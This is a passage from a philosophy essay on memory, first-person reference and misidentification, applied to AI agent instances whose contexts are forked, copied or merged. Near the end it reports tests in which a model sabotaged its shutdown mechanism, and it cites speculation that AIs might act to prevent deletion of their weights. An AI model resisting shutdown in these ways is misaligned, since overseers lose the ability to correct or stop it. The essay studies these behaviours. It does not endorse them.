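*Memory and immunity to error through misidentification* (Fernández 2014) offers an explanation of Evans's premise. Fernández thinks perception represents how events stand in relation to the perceiver. Someone who sees a ship sees it as ahead of her, or to her left. He argues that a memory represents both an event and the past perception of it. So when she remembers the ship, her memory represents her as having had it to her left. She is part of what she remembers even if she does not appear in the scene. She can therefore misidentify herself only if her memory is inaccurate.

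*Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account* (James 2021) sets out the fuller version from Fernández's 2019 book, *Memory: A Self-Referential Account*. In that version, the content of a memory includes its own cause. If Larry seems to remember seeing the windows, his memory represents itself as caused by Larry's having seen them. Fernández also defines the immunity so that a judgement "I was F" lacks it only if its grounds could accurately represent somebody as F while the judge is wrong because he takes that person to be himself.

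Together these give memory logical immunity. Larry's impression represents itself as coming from something Larry saw, but it came from something Earl saw, so it is inaccurate. A judgment based on an inaccurate impression can't count as a failure of the immunity. The same is true of any other memory transplant, however faithful the copy.

### Seeing oneself from outside

Observer memories don't obviously fit this account. In an observer memory, a person remembers a scene from a viewpoint outside his own body and sees himself in it. According to the editors' introduction to a 2021 issue of Estudios de Filosofía on memory and perception, many theorists, including Fernández, regard such memories as distorted, while others think they can authentically represent past experience despite the detached viewpoint.

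Suppose a man remembers, as if from above, two skiers in red jackets colliding on a slope and one of them falling. He takes the one who fell to be himself, but he was the other. If his memory represents only the slope, the jackets and the fall, it may be perfectly accurate, and his mistake is to identify the wrong skier as himself. If it also represents him as the one who fell, the memory is inaccurate, and the case is not a counterexample to immunity.

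The philosopher Kourken Michaelian rejects Fernández's view that a memory's content always includes the rememberer's own past perception. He argues that, without that view, observer memories show that episodic memory is open to misidentification. Perrin and McCarroll (2023), in *Immunity to error through misidentification in observer memories*, look for a middle position, which they call a moderate separatist account. They reject the assumption that a memory that feels as though it includes oneself must also represent oneself. They argue that the self is part of the content in some kinds of observer memory but not in others, so the kinds differ in what they imply for this immunity.

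Evans's defenders could concede, without much loss, that observer memories are not immune to misidentification. Shoemaker already distinguished remembering an act from the inside from remembering it as an onlooker. Someone who remembers as an onlooker has to identify a figure, much as Wittgenstein's man had to identify whose bump he saw in the mirror. Evans's claim is most plausible for memories from the inside, where there is no figure. But Fernández wanted to explain the immunity by the nature of memory content in general. If some observer memories are accurate and leave the self out, his explanation doesn't cover all memories.

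### Immunity without assurance

James objects that Fernández has secured the immunity by definition. In his example, from the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*, Gayle tells her family that the actress Delta Burke once winked at her, but her sister Linda says that it happened to Linda. James supposes that Gayle is sincere, that she was there, and that she now has a mental image of Burke winking at her. On Fernández's theory, a mental image counts as a memory if images of its kind tend to come from experiencing an event and tend to make people believe that they experienced it. Gayle's image qualifies, and she seems to be right about everything except whom Burke winked at.

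James thinks such errors are familiar, and he cites studies of people who borrow one another's memories and of twins who disagree about which of them a memory belongs to. Fernández can still deny that Gayle's judgement is a counterexample, because his definition considers only accurate grounds. Gayle's memory is not fully accurate, since it represents her as the person who received the wink.

According to James, this makes the immunity empty, because it gives Gayle no protection. Someone who feels a pain can rule out that it is another person's, because being aware of a pain in this way means feeling it oneself. Gayle can't rule out that the wink was for Linda, and it makes sense for her to wonder. James compares Fernández's result to the claim that a person remembers only his own experiences, which is true if we refuse to call anything else remembering. Fernández concludes from the immunity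 that in memory we are aware of ourselves as beings with a history, but James argues that this already follows from Fernández's theory of content. In *Defending functionalism and self-reference in memory* (2021), Fernández replies that he can answer James and two other critics without changing the assumptions of his theory.

Gayle may not be the best example, because she saw the wink. She could know from watching that Delta Burke winked at someone. This would be ordinary knowledge from the outside, and both Evans and Shoemaker accept that a person can have such knowledge and still be mistaken about who was who. But James's general complaint also applies to Evans. If a transplanted memory is an illusion, a patient who wonders whether he was ever in Barcelona gets no help from learning that his possible error would not count as misidentification, because that only classifies the error and he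 wants to know whether he has made one.

### Illusions in the agent cases

In the fork, B's context is a copy of A's, and B tells the shop's owner, "I ran the migration." If Evans's premise holds for B, the transcript represents B as having run the migration. B didn't run it, so its claim about its own past is false. But B has not mistaken itself for A, because on this view B never got information about another instance from the transcript. Although A did run the migration, B's mistake is then a case of "no act", like that of the man who dreamt of locking the door on the night his wife locked it.

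Evans and Shoemaker would disagree about how B should respond to a correction. If the owner says only, "You didn't run that," then on Shoemaker's view B can keep the rest of the transcript and say that another instance ran the migration. On Evans's view, the transcript no longer gives B a reason to think that anyone ran it, and B ought to check the database. If the owner says instead, "The harness copied you from the instance that ran it," B can report that the job is done. Morgan would point out that B now has the owner's word that the migration was run.

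How reasonable it is for B to guess that another instance did the work depends on what else B knows. Human beings don't receive one another's memories, so if a man learns that something he seems to remember never happened to him, the most likely explanation is a dream or a confusion. An agent may know that its harness copies contexts many times a day. If it then learns that it did not do the work in its transcript, the most likely explanation is that another instance did. The agent relies on its knowledge of the harness as well as the transcript, so this doesn't refute Evans, but it limits the practical importance of his point. Where copying is common and agents know about it, they will usually be right to infer that another instance did the work.

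The report involves no illusion, at least before compaction, because the harness put A's message into B's context under the name of the subagent db-worker. The context therefore represents db-worker as having run the migration. If B still took the "I" in the message to mean itself, it would know that someone ran the migration but be wrong about who. Evans can accept this as misidentification, because his claim is about memory and B is relying on another instance's message.

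In the merge, B reads a summary in which a single "I" ran the migration and changed the order form. On Evans's view, the part about the migration is an illusion and the part about the order form is an accurate record. If the owner tells B that another instance wrote one of the two entries, but not which one, B must withdraw both claims about itself, as it must on Shoemaker's view. It can still say that some instance did each job, if it trusts the notes. Here, too, the owner has told B something new, that a second instance's work went into the file.

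### "I", a name, or nobody

All this assumes that a record represents the instance that reads it, as Evans thinks a memory represents the person who has it. He thinks human memories come in only one form, but records are text, which engineers and models write in several ways.

The first is the sentence from the fork and the merge, "I ran migration 0042." A wrote it, so "I" refers to A and the sentence is true. The reason to think it is about B is the harness's label, which marks it as the model's own earlier output. So an agent's record fits Klein and Nichols's two-component account better than Evans's. The text records what happened, and the label indicates whose act it was. In the fork, the text is right and the label misleads B. If the text by itself counts as B's ground, B knows about a real act and has attributed it to the wrong instance, as Shoemaker would say. Evans's description is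 correct only if the text and its label form a single ground.

A record may also name the agent, as in "db-worker ran migration 0042." To conclude "I ran the migration" from this line, an instance must also believe that it is db-worker. If that belief is false, the instance has misidentified itself on any account of misidentification, because its conclusion is based partly on that belief. A log that lists several named agents is rather like an observer memory, because the reader has to work out which figure it is.

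A third kind of record mentions nobody. The tool's output in the fork, "0042 applied, 18,204 rows moved, 0 errors", is accurate whoever issued the command. If B relies on this line alone when it says "I ran the migration", B has added the "I", and the line can't be an illusion about B because it doesn't mention B. The same is true of the passive "Migration 0042 was run". Since B's transcript contains the tool's output as well as A's first-person sentences, even the fork fits Evans's description only in part.

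For agents, then, the immunity would depend on the grammar of the record. If the harness's summariser wrote "migration 0042 was run" instead of "I have run migration 0042", B's false claim would change from an illusion into a misidentification, although the same instance did the work and B gave the owner the same answer. A defender of Evans can accept this, since a judgement's immunity always depended on its grounds. But Evans thought that all apparent memories of doing something represent oneself, and the same is not true of records in general.

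The defender could instead say that the relevant content is what the model takes a line to mean, whatever its wording. Someone who finds "posted the letter" in his diary reads it as "I posted the letter", although the sentence has no subject. If an agent likewise reads every line about finished work as a record of its own work, its grounds may all be first-personal, and its false claims may all be illusions about itself. The immunity would then hold for every record, but only because the agent never leaves open that another instance did the work.

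## The view that an agent reading a record is not remembering

Shoemaker and Evans disagree about what a patient can learn from a transplanted memory, and applying their views to agents in the last two sections required treating a transcript as something like a memory. A sceptic can object that an agent's stored past is text, and that reading about an act is not remembering it. On this view, the immunity claim doesn't apply to agents because it covers judgements based on memory, so an agent that wrongly says "I ran the migration" is not a counterexample.

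### An unsigned diary

Suppose a woman finds an unsigned diary in her childhood home. One entry reads "Told Father about the car." She doesn't remember telling him, but the handwriting looks like hers, so she concludes that she did. If the diary is her sister's, she makes the same error as the man who mistook a photograph of his brother for one of himself. Her judgement rests on two beliefs, that the diary's writer told her father and that she is the writer, and the second is false. This doesn't threaten the immunity of memory, because she inferred that she told him and didn't remember it.

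The sceptic thinks an agent is in her position with respect to everything it has ever done. Perrier and Bennett (2025) supply the main premise in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, where they argue that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory. An ordinary software agent updates an internal state after each step, but a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and a memory file only adds to the text it processes. "Memory is just another form of context," they write. They consider the objection that the weights preserve information much as memory does, but reply that nobody can reliably find particular memories there. The objection fails anyway for an instance's own acts, since those never reach the weights.

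Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, compares agents to Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, which gives the sceptic a stronger case than the diary does. Jimmie G. could form no new memories, and every few minutes he believed again that it was 1945. But he was the same person throughout, so if he had kept a diary, he would have been reading his own entries. Menon thinks that agents start afresh with each call and that there is "no continuous experiencer between calls".

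### The trail of sugar

The diary's finder had to get from "the writer did it" to "I did it". Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, explains why this is a real step. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, and eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

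Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in this explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, that would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. An agent's record can describe whoever ran the migration in many ways, such as "the instance that wrote this line" or "the instance at work at 14:02". To conclude "I ran the migration", the agent must also believe that it is that instance.

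Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They could agree on which sentences in the book are true, so their disagreement can't be about anything in it. In the fork, A and B have the same text at 14:10, and nothing in it determines which of them is reading it. Unlike the campers, they don't disagree, since each will say that it ran the migration.

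Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected Perry's lesson in 2013, arguing that the special importance of words like "I" is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* defends Perry against them. The sceptic about agent memory doesn't need to take a side, because a reader who identifies agents by name must still know which name is his.

### One command, written and copied

The diary comparison is easy to accept for summaries and memory files but much harder to accept for an instance's own unsummarised context. If B reports a command it wrote a moment ago, it seems odd to say that B is consulting a document. A defender of agent memory might say that B has a first-person ground for this report that it would lack if it had only read the same command in a copy. Most current language models are transformers, and the way transformers work makes this claim difficult to maintain.

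A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and this computation uses that token and the ones before it, never the ones after it. So, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the state at any position "depends only on the prefix", the text up to that point. If θ stands for the weights and x₁ to xₜ for the first t tokens, the state at position t is

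$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

The formula has no term for who produced the tokens, so the same weights and tokens give the same states whoever wrote them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts also give different states, at least under conditions that hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Under those conditions, the states preserve the text exactly, but they contain nothing about its history that the text and the weights don't already determine.

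Suppose first that B writes the command `migrate up 0042`, which for simplicity we can treat as three tokens, `migrate`, `up` and `0042`. B's context ends with "I'll run the migration now." The model computes the states for this text and uses the last one to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate step then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, in this case `migrate`. The model computes the state for `migrate` and a new set of probabilities, the next pick is `up`, and so on. The harness then runs the finished command.

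Suppose A writes the command and the harness copies the text to B. B's model processes the sentence, the three tokens and the output in a single pass, called prefill, without choosing any of the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) contrasts prefill with decode, in which the model generates tokens one at a time. But each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so computing the states together or in turn gives mathematically the same result. B ends up with the same states as if it had written the command, and it is exactly as likely to tell the shop's owner "I ran the migration".

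Whatever in the model made `migrate` likely was in the states for "I'll run the migration now", and B also computes those states when it processes the copy. This answers the objection that the writer of a command has an intention that a reader lacks. The only difference between the two histories is the random pick, which left nothing behind except the token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that trained models register whether a text came from their own weights, but this doesn't distinguish A from B, because they have the same weights.

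A is in no better position than B. Servers usually store part of the states, called keys and values, in a cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If the server discards A's cache during a pause, the model later recomputes everything from the text, just as it does for B. If the server keeps the cache and lets B use it, B works from the same numbers the model computed while A was writing.

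### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the computer adds first. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested how this affects cached states. They ran three small open models on a set of mathematics problems with 16-bit numbers, and compared runs that used the cache with runs that recomputed all the earlier text at every step. The two methods always produced different text, even when the model took the most probable token each time. With 32-bit numbers, the numerical difference shrank by more than eight orders of magnitude, and no token changed.

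The equivalence is therefore exact in mathematics but only approximate on actual machines. Chodavarapu and Xu also found that the difference was systematic, not random, so the states may retain a faint trace of how the model processed the text.

This trace is a poor candidate for a first-person ground because it depends on how the server carried out the computation, not on which instance acted. If the server recomputed A's states, A's own command would lose the trace, and if B took over A's cache, B would acquire it. Other rounding differences are also unrelated to who wrote the text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of the variation between answers to the same prompt to how many users' requests the server processes together. In the experiments of *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the server handled one request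 at a time without a cache, and the model repeated its answers token for token.

### What the equivalence proves

The equivalence shows that any difference between B's own command and the copied one as grounds lies outside B's states. If only those states determine whether B remembers a command, then B remembers either both commands or neither. The sceptic concludes that B remembers neither. Someone convinced that an instance remembers what it wrote a moment ago can use the same argument to conclude that B at least quasi-remembers A's command.

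If the sceptic is right, an instance halfway through the sentence "I'll run the migration now" would know the first half only from a record, because a model works from its own earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. B also need not go through the two steps that Perry and the diary's finder did. Perry first believed that some shopper was making a mess and only later that he was the shopper, but B need not first take the command to be merely somebody's and then decide that it is its own. The sceptic can reply, with Coliva and Wright, that a judgement may depend on an identity even if nobody reasons from it. For example, a person who assumes without thinking that every diary in the house is hers still learns about the past by reading.

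A defender of agent memory could instead deny that identical states mean identical grounds. After his transplant, Larry's brain might be in the same state as the brain of someone who visited the Sagrada Familia, but many philosophers would still say that only the visitor remembers it. Likewise, B might remember its own command but only have a copy of A's, because the two records have different histories. This would preserve a kind of immunity for agents, but B couldn't use it to find out who ran the migration, just as it couldn't use the rule "whatever I remember doing, I did".

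### Missing reasoning and a new model

The argument assumes that A and B have the same tokens and weights, but in practice either may differ. Suppose A wrote, before issuing the command, that the test run had passed and that there was a backup from that morning, and the harness copies the command to B without this reasoning. A's states then depend on tokens that B never received. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that what isn't in the tokens the model processes can't constrain its next action.

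*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies a formal version of this situation. A generator produces each block of text from the visible text so far and a private state of k bits that never appears in the output. An observer can recover the next token's probabilities from the visible text alone by estimating which private states are likely given that text. But the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible private states, 2^k, so it is feasible for a few bits but not for a page of reasoning. B could guess that whoever ran the migration had checked for a backup, but A had the reasoning in its context.

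So A has a ground that B lacks, but that ground is additional text, the reasoning in A's context, rather than a special way of knowing the text they share. If the harness deletes that reasoning before the next turn, A is in the same position as B.

The weights can change too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model composing verse that has just written "His hunger" and plans to use the word "rabbit" later. If an operator switches to another model at this point, the new one receives the words but not the keys and values that carried the plan, because these are useless with different weights. It may or may not form the same plan. *Where is the Mind?* concludes that such a conversation hosts successive minds. If the operator changed the model behind A at 14:05, A's job would continue without a break, but the new model would have to work out the earlier plans from the text. The diary comparison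 would then fit even an instance's own complete transcript.

### Otto's notebook

The sceptic assumes that text outside the model can't be memory. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue against this assumption for human beings. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They say it would beg the question to object that Otto's information isn't in his head.

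They list four features that make the notebook count. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted the information in the past. They regard the fourth as debatable, since someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

An agent's context easily satisfies the first two criteria, because the model processes it on every call. It is less clear whether memory files meet the criteria. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies them to agents' memory stores and finds that easy access depends on the speed of the store, while regular consultation and automatic acceptance depend on the software loop around the model. An agent that has to decide to search its files, and sometimes doesn't, is less like Otto than one whose harness loads the relevant entries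 before every step.

The sceptic may reply that Otto only perceives what is in his notebook, whereas Inga has direct access to her memory. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and his notebook form one system, information passing between them isn't perception of anything outside it. This answer is more convincing for a language model than for Otto, because Otto needs his eyes to read the notebook but not to recall his other memories, while a model processes a copied sentence in the same way as the last sentence it wrote.

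However, Otto's belief is about a museum's address, which would be just as true in anyone's notebook. Suppose instead that he reads "I had lunch with Inga on Tuesday". He may believe it in the full sense that Clark and Chalmers describe without remembering the lunch from the inside. If a nurse has given him another patient's notebook by mistake, he will be wrong about who had lunch. So even if a notebook can be part of someone's memory, first-person judgements based on it may not be immune to misidentification. That depends on whether a swapped notebook is more like a transplanted memory or a misplaced diary.

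### Remembering without a trace

Some recent theories of memory challenge the sceptic on different grounds. On a causal theory, I remember an event only if my experience of it left a trace in me that helps to produce my present memory. In an agent, only the text could plausibly be such a trace, so a causal theorist must either accept traces outside the model or deny that agents remember what they did.

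Barkasi (2024), in *Consumer-side reference through promiscuous memory traces*, questions whether even human memories are about particular events because those events produced them, as philosophers generally assume. Memory traces are "promiscuous", meaning roughly that a memory has causal links to many events, so causation alone doesn't settle which of them it is about. Barkasi argues that attempts to find one privileged link fail, and that the answer must depend at least partly on how the memory is used. He outlines two theories on which use alone determines what a memory is about. Both are compatible with simulationism, which treats remembering as, roughly, a reliable way of imagining one's past.

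If remembering doesn't require a memory trace, the sceptic can't object that agents lack one. An agent that reconstructs its morning from a summary might then be remembering, as long as the process is usually accurate about the past. But Shoemaker relied on an undivided causal chain to determine whose past a quasi-memory came from. Anyone who doesn't require such a chain needs another account of what makes a remembered past one's own.

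### Three cases of reading

For the sceptic, B makes the same mistake in the fork as the diary finder. A's claim is true but lacks immunity, because A too must assume that it is the writer. By Clark and Chalmers's first three criteria, the transcript is as much a part of B's memory as of A's. Only the fourth favours A, since B did not yet exist when A wrote and accepted the sentences. Without that criterion, the transcript that the sceptic treats as a diary is a shared memory, and Shoemaker and Evans would again disagree about whether B has knowledge of A's act or an illusion about itself. Barkasi's approach would support Shoemaker. Both instances can use the transcript for the same purpose, such as to avoid running the migration twice, so for both it would be about the same real event.

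The sceptic treats the report like the fork, since B is reading in both cases and only the evidence about who acted differs. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can serve the same function as the notebook. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, and at tournaments his wife Nell recognised people for him. If an orchestrator relied on a subagent that heavily, it might count as believing that the migration was done even before it read the subagent's message. It still wouldn't have run the migration, any more than Wooden had recognised the people his wife named. A simulationist finds it harder to distinguish the report from memory. B could build an accurate account of the migration from A's message, and if remembering doesn't require a trace, the only reason to deny that B remembers the migration is that the past isn't B's.

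The merge is the sceptic's strongest case. The harness has cleared B's context, so no one can appeal to the equivalence between written and copied tokens, and a third run of the model wrote the summary. It is as if an editor had combined two sisters' diaries and used "I" for both. Only half of the summary's one sentence would meet Clark and Chalmers's fourth criterion, because B accepted the entry about the order form when it wrote it but never accepted the one about the migration. But B can't tell which half, and Clark and Chalmers don't settle whether Otto believes what someone else has written in his notebook. For a simulationist, remembering depends on how reliable the process is. A file that pools several instances' notes without names is unreliable about who did what, so B may not count as remembering even its own change to the order form. If B had been the only instance writing to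 the file, the same sentence might have counted as a memory.

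## The view that the answer depends on what "I" refers to

Shoemaker, Evans and the sceptic disagree about what B can learn from its record, but all three would take the "I" in "I ran the migration" to refer to B. Salje questions this assumption in the human case. She agrees with Evans that a transplanted memory is not a counterexample to the immunity, but she thinks his explanation works only if the patient's "I" refers to the patient. It might refer to the donor, or to nobody in particular. If "I" is equally flexible for agents, B's claim could be true even though A ran the migration.

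### Three ways of being the thinker

When Larry wakes with his impression of the coloured windows, he takes the scene to be part of his own past. Salje accepts that the impression presents its subject to him as "me", but she thinks it is a further question who that subject is. Philosophers usually answer it with the rule that "I" refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs, and Salje accepts this rule too.

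Her doubt is about the word "thinker". She quotes six statements of the rule and finds little overlap between them. In one, "I" refers to whoever uses it, in another to whoever produced it, and in another to whoever grasps the thought. Nobody notices the difference in ordinary life, because the same person does all of these things.

The philosopher John Campbell distinguished two senses in which a thought can belong to someone. He did so to make sense of thought insertion, a delusion in schizophrenia in which patients believe that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. It sounds contradictory to say that I am having a thought that isn't mine. Campbell suggests that the thought is the patient's in one sense, because it occurs in his mind and he can report it directly, but that the patient believes it belongs in another sense to the person who formed it.

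Salje develops this into three roles. The entertainer of a thought is the person who can report having it by introspection alone. Its author is the person whose experiences, beliefs or reasoning gave it its content. Its neural thinker is the person whose brain physically sustains it.

In the transplant case, different people fill these roles. Larry entertains the thought "I was in the Sagrada Familia", but Earl is its author, because its content depends on what Earl saw. Salje notes that, according to psychology, people partly reconstruct their memories whenever they recall them, so Larry will add details of his own. She therefore calls it a simplifying fiction to compare a memory to a document saved on one computer and opened on another. But the judgement she is interested in is only that "I" was in the church, and none of that content came from Larry.

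It is harder to say who the neural thinker is, since the tissue grew in Earl's head and now works in Larry's. One could say that it became part of Larry's brain when the surgeons connected it, or that it is still Earl's, especially if he only lent it. Salje compares this to a transplanted heart, where there may be no single right answer to whether it is still the donor's. If the same is true of the tissue, neither man is the only neural thinker, and "I" has no unique referent on the reading where it means the neural thinker.

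### Immunity for three different reasons

Larry misidentifies himself only if his impression lets him know that someone was in the church and his "I" picks out the wrong person.

If "I" refers to Larry, his judgement is false, but Salje agrees with Evans that his mistake is an illusion about his own past. If "I" refers to Earl, the judgement is true, since Earl did visit the church, so there is no error. If "I" refers to neither man in particular, the judgement is defective, but Larry hasn't mistaken one person for another, because his "I" doesn't pick anyone out.

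The immunity holds in each case, but for a different reason. Many philosophers have taken it as a sign that memory gives people direct knowledge of themselves as themselves. Salje concludes that it needn't always be. If Larry's "I" refers to Earl, for example, part of the explanation for the immunity is that a person can have a first-person thought about someone else.

Salje's argument is weakest where "I" refers to Larry, which many people would find the most natural reading. There she says that the impression gives Larry no knowledge of anyone else's visit. Yet she allows that if "I" refers to nobody in particular, the impression does seem to give him the knowledge that someone was in the church. It is hard to see why he would have this knowledge in only one of the two cases, when they differ only in what "I" refers to. If he has it in both, he makes exactly the mistake Shoemaker described.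 A follower of Shoemaker could therefore accept Salje's three roles and still deny that the immunity survives on every reading.

Taking "I" to refer to Earl has an odd consequence. Suppose Larry tells a nurse, "I was in the Sagrada Familia, and I have a headache." Earl went to the church and Larry has the headache, so the nurse can't conclude that one person was in the church and has a headache. Salje acknowledges that "I" could then change its reference in the middle of an inference, which she finds striking. Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject her assumption that Larry's judgement takes over the "I" of the impression, and say that the judgement is a new thought of his own, whoever the "I" in the impression refers to.

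She doesn't think any of the three readings is the single correct one. People learned to think of themselves as "I" in conditions where they never had to choose between the roles, so she sees no reason to expect the concept to single one out. In a case like Larry's, the reference of "I" may strictly be indeterminate, although context can make one reading more natural than another.

### The three roles in an agent

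Salje writes only about people, so applying her roles to agents goes beyond her argument. In the fork, the entertainer would be B, the instance that now has the sentence in its context. The author would be A, whose work gave the sentence its content. The closest thing to the neural thinker would be the weights, which both instances share.

The entertainer is the least certain match, because Salje defines it by introspection and it is unclear whether language models can introspect. The author fits an agent better than it fits Larry. The document saved on one computer and opened on another is a fiction about human memory, but it is close to a literal description of the fork, because the harness copies A's text to B word for word.

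Unlike the donor and recipient of the transplanted tissue, A and B ran from the same weights all along, so it makes no sense to ask which of them the weights originally belonged to. If "I" refers to the one instance whose weights these are, B's "I" has no unique referent, because there is no such instance. But someone might say that the weights themselves are the thinker, in which case B's "I" would refer to the model, which ran the migration through A.

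Physical chips are a more literal counterpart to brain tissue, but they are a poor candidate for the thinker. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

### Personas, threads and systems

People who write about AI identity have proposed several other things that an AI's "I" might cover. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six:

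- the weights
- a persona, meaning a character that a model plays
- one conversation with its accumulated context
- a model together with its tools, prompts and memory
- a succession of related models
- all the instances that run from the same weights at one time

Some of these contain others, while some only overlap. For example, one model can play many personas, and a new model can take over an old model's persona. *The Artificial Self* argues that several of these boundaries are coherent and that the choice between them affects behaviour. An AI that identifies with its weights might try to prevent their deletion, while one that identifies with its persona might try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data.

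Biology has similar cases, such as Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. A forester who fells one trunk can reasonably say he has cut down a tree, even though a geneticist can reasonably say the tree is still standing.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes another candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. In the abstract for the Simons Foundation's seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to this entity rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which needn't be stored on any one machine but is still a single thing that a customer can rely on. Chalmers calls the underlying sequence a thread, which is roughly a series of instances that each receive the conversation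 so far from the one before. Jonathan Birch rejects this way of finding a lasting conversation partner, which he associates with Parfit's view of personal identity.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two competing views of what might count as a mind. On the instance-persona view, the candidate is a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one character. On the model-persona view, the candidate is all such stretches of the same character in the same model, taken together across conversations. In the table below, "persona" has the second, wider sense.

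### Where the claim is true

The table shows what happens to "I ran the migration" if B's "I" refers to each of the main candidates. As before, "ran" means issued the command, and A and B run on the same weights. In the report, the harness has not yet compacted B's context, so the name "db-worker" is still in it.

| What B's "I" refers to | Fork | Report | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running instance | False | False | False |
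| The author of the claim's content | True | False | No definite referent |
| The thread | True | False | No definite referent |
| The persona | True | True if db-worker has the same persona | True if A and B have the same persona |
| The weights | True | True | True |
| The whole multi-agent system | True | True | True |

In the fork, B repeats first-person sentences that A wrote, so A is the author of their content. In the report, the "I" would come from B's misreading of A's message, so B is the author of the claim, and the claim is false.

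In the merge, no single instance wrote the summary's one sentence. Someone could separate its two halves and say that B's answer repeats only the part that came from A, which would make the answer true. But B uses the same "I" when it says that it changed the order form.

In the fork case, A's and B's threads both include A's work before 14:10. The migration was part of that work, so both instances can truthfully say that they ran it. In the report case, only A's message reached B, so the migration isn't in B's thread. In the merge case, only the summary links B's present context to B's earlier work, and it links that context just as closely to A's work.

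Letting "I" refer to something wide makes misidentification rarer, because the error requires a false claim and a wider "I" makes fewer claims false, but it doesn't rule the error out. If the orchestrator gives the migration to a subagent that runs on another company's model, "I ran the migration" is false even if "I" refers to the weights. If an outside contractor's agent writes in the shared file, a summary could lead B to claim work that no part of the shop's own system did. An "I" wide enough to cover every possible writer of the record would prevent the error, but then "I ran the migration" would mean no more than "someone ran the migration".

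### Whether an agent can settle it

If we ask an agent what it means by "I", its answer might depend mostly on how we phrase the question. *The Artificial Self* reports that AI systems rarely have a clear sense of which identity to adopt, and that many follow cues from the user and the context. Without such cues, they often answer as a human would, although the human pattern doesn't fit their situation.

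*This Is So Claude!* also warns that a model's ability to adopt a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is real. That warning is about minds and may not apply to what words refer to. If the members of a sect all agreed to use "I" for the whole sect, their sentences could be true without the members becoming one person. Engineers could likewise instruct every instance to use "I" for the whole system, which would change what B's claim means but wouldn't give B any of A's knowledge.

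Salje's reason for leaving the reference of "I" open is also weaker for agents than for people. She thinks ordinary life never forces anyone to choose between the one who entertains a thought and its author. In a system that forks contexts, the two are routinely different, and the people who run it often need to know which one an agent means by "I".

Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research of whether models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer hosted the only copy of them and that they would never run again, resistance increased in those that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the added text also told models the shutdown was permanent,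 which could increase resistance even in a model that didn't care about its copies.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asks when a model's statement about itself counts as evidence for what it says. One of her requirements, the Reference Condition, is that a first-person report is about the system producing it only if its "I" refers to that system. She tested this mainly with questions about consciousness, on models whose developers have published the intermediate stages of training.

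Base models, which have learned only to continue text, did badly. In 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, Šekrst found 62 in which an "I" claimed to be an AI, all of them accidental. Another base model, OLMo 2, produced 765 such claims, but 74 percent were in response to prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that the model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, but not to speak as a machine itself.

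The assistant that OLMo's developers trained from this model, by contrast, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day. It referred to itself as an AI in about 34 percent of answers, but in only about 5 percent without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

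Šekrst claims that the base models fail the Reference Condition. Her claim about the trained assistant is only that its descriptions of itself are unstable, and she allows that its "I" may refer to the deployed system whatever it says afterwards. Her models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and she doesn't claim that the results carry over to the far larger ones in commercial use. She also didn't ask her models about their past actions.

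The Reference Condition is still useful for B's claim. If B's "I" refers to B, the claim meets the condition but is false. If "I" refers to A as the author, the claim is true but fails the condition, because it isn't about the instance that produced it. The claim would then mislead an owner who hears it and asks B for details, even though it is true.

Šekrst's other requirement is that whatever a report describes must have helped to produce the report. B's claim in the fork meets this requirement, because a failed migration would have changed the tool's output in the transcript and probably B's answer too. So B's claim can be good evidence that the migration took place but poor evidence about who ran it.

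### "I built a house"

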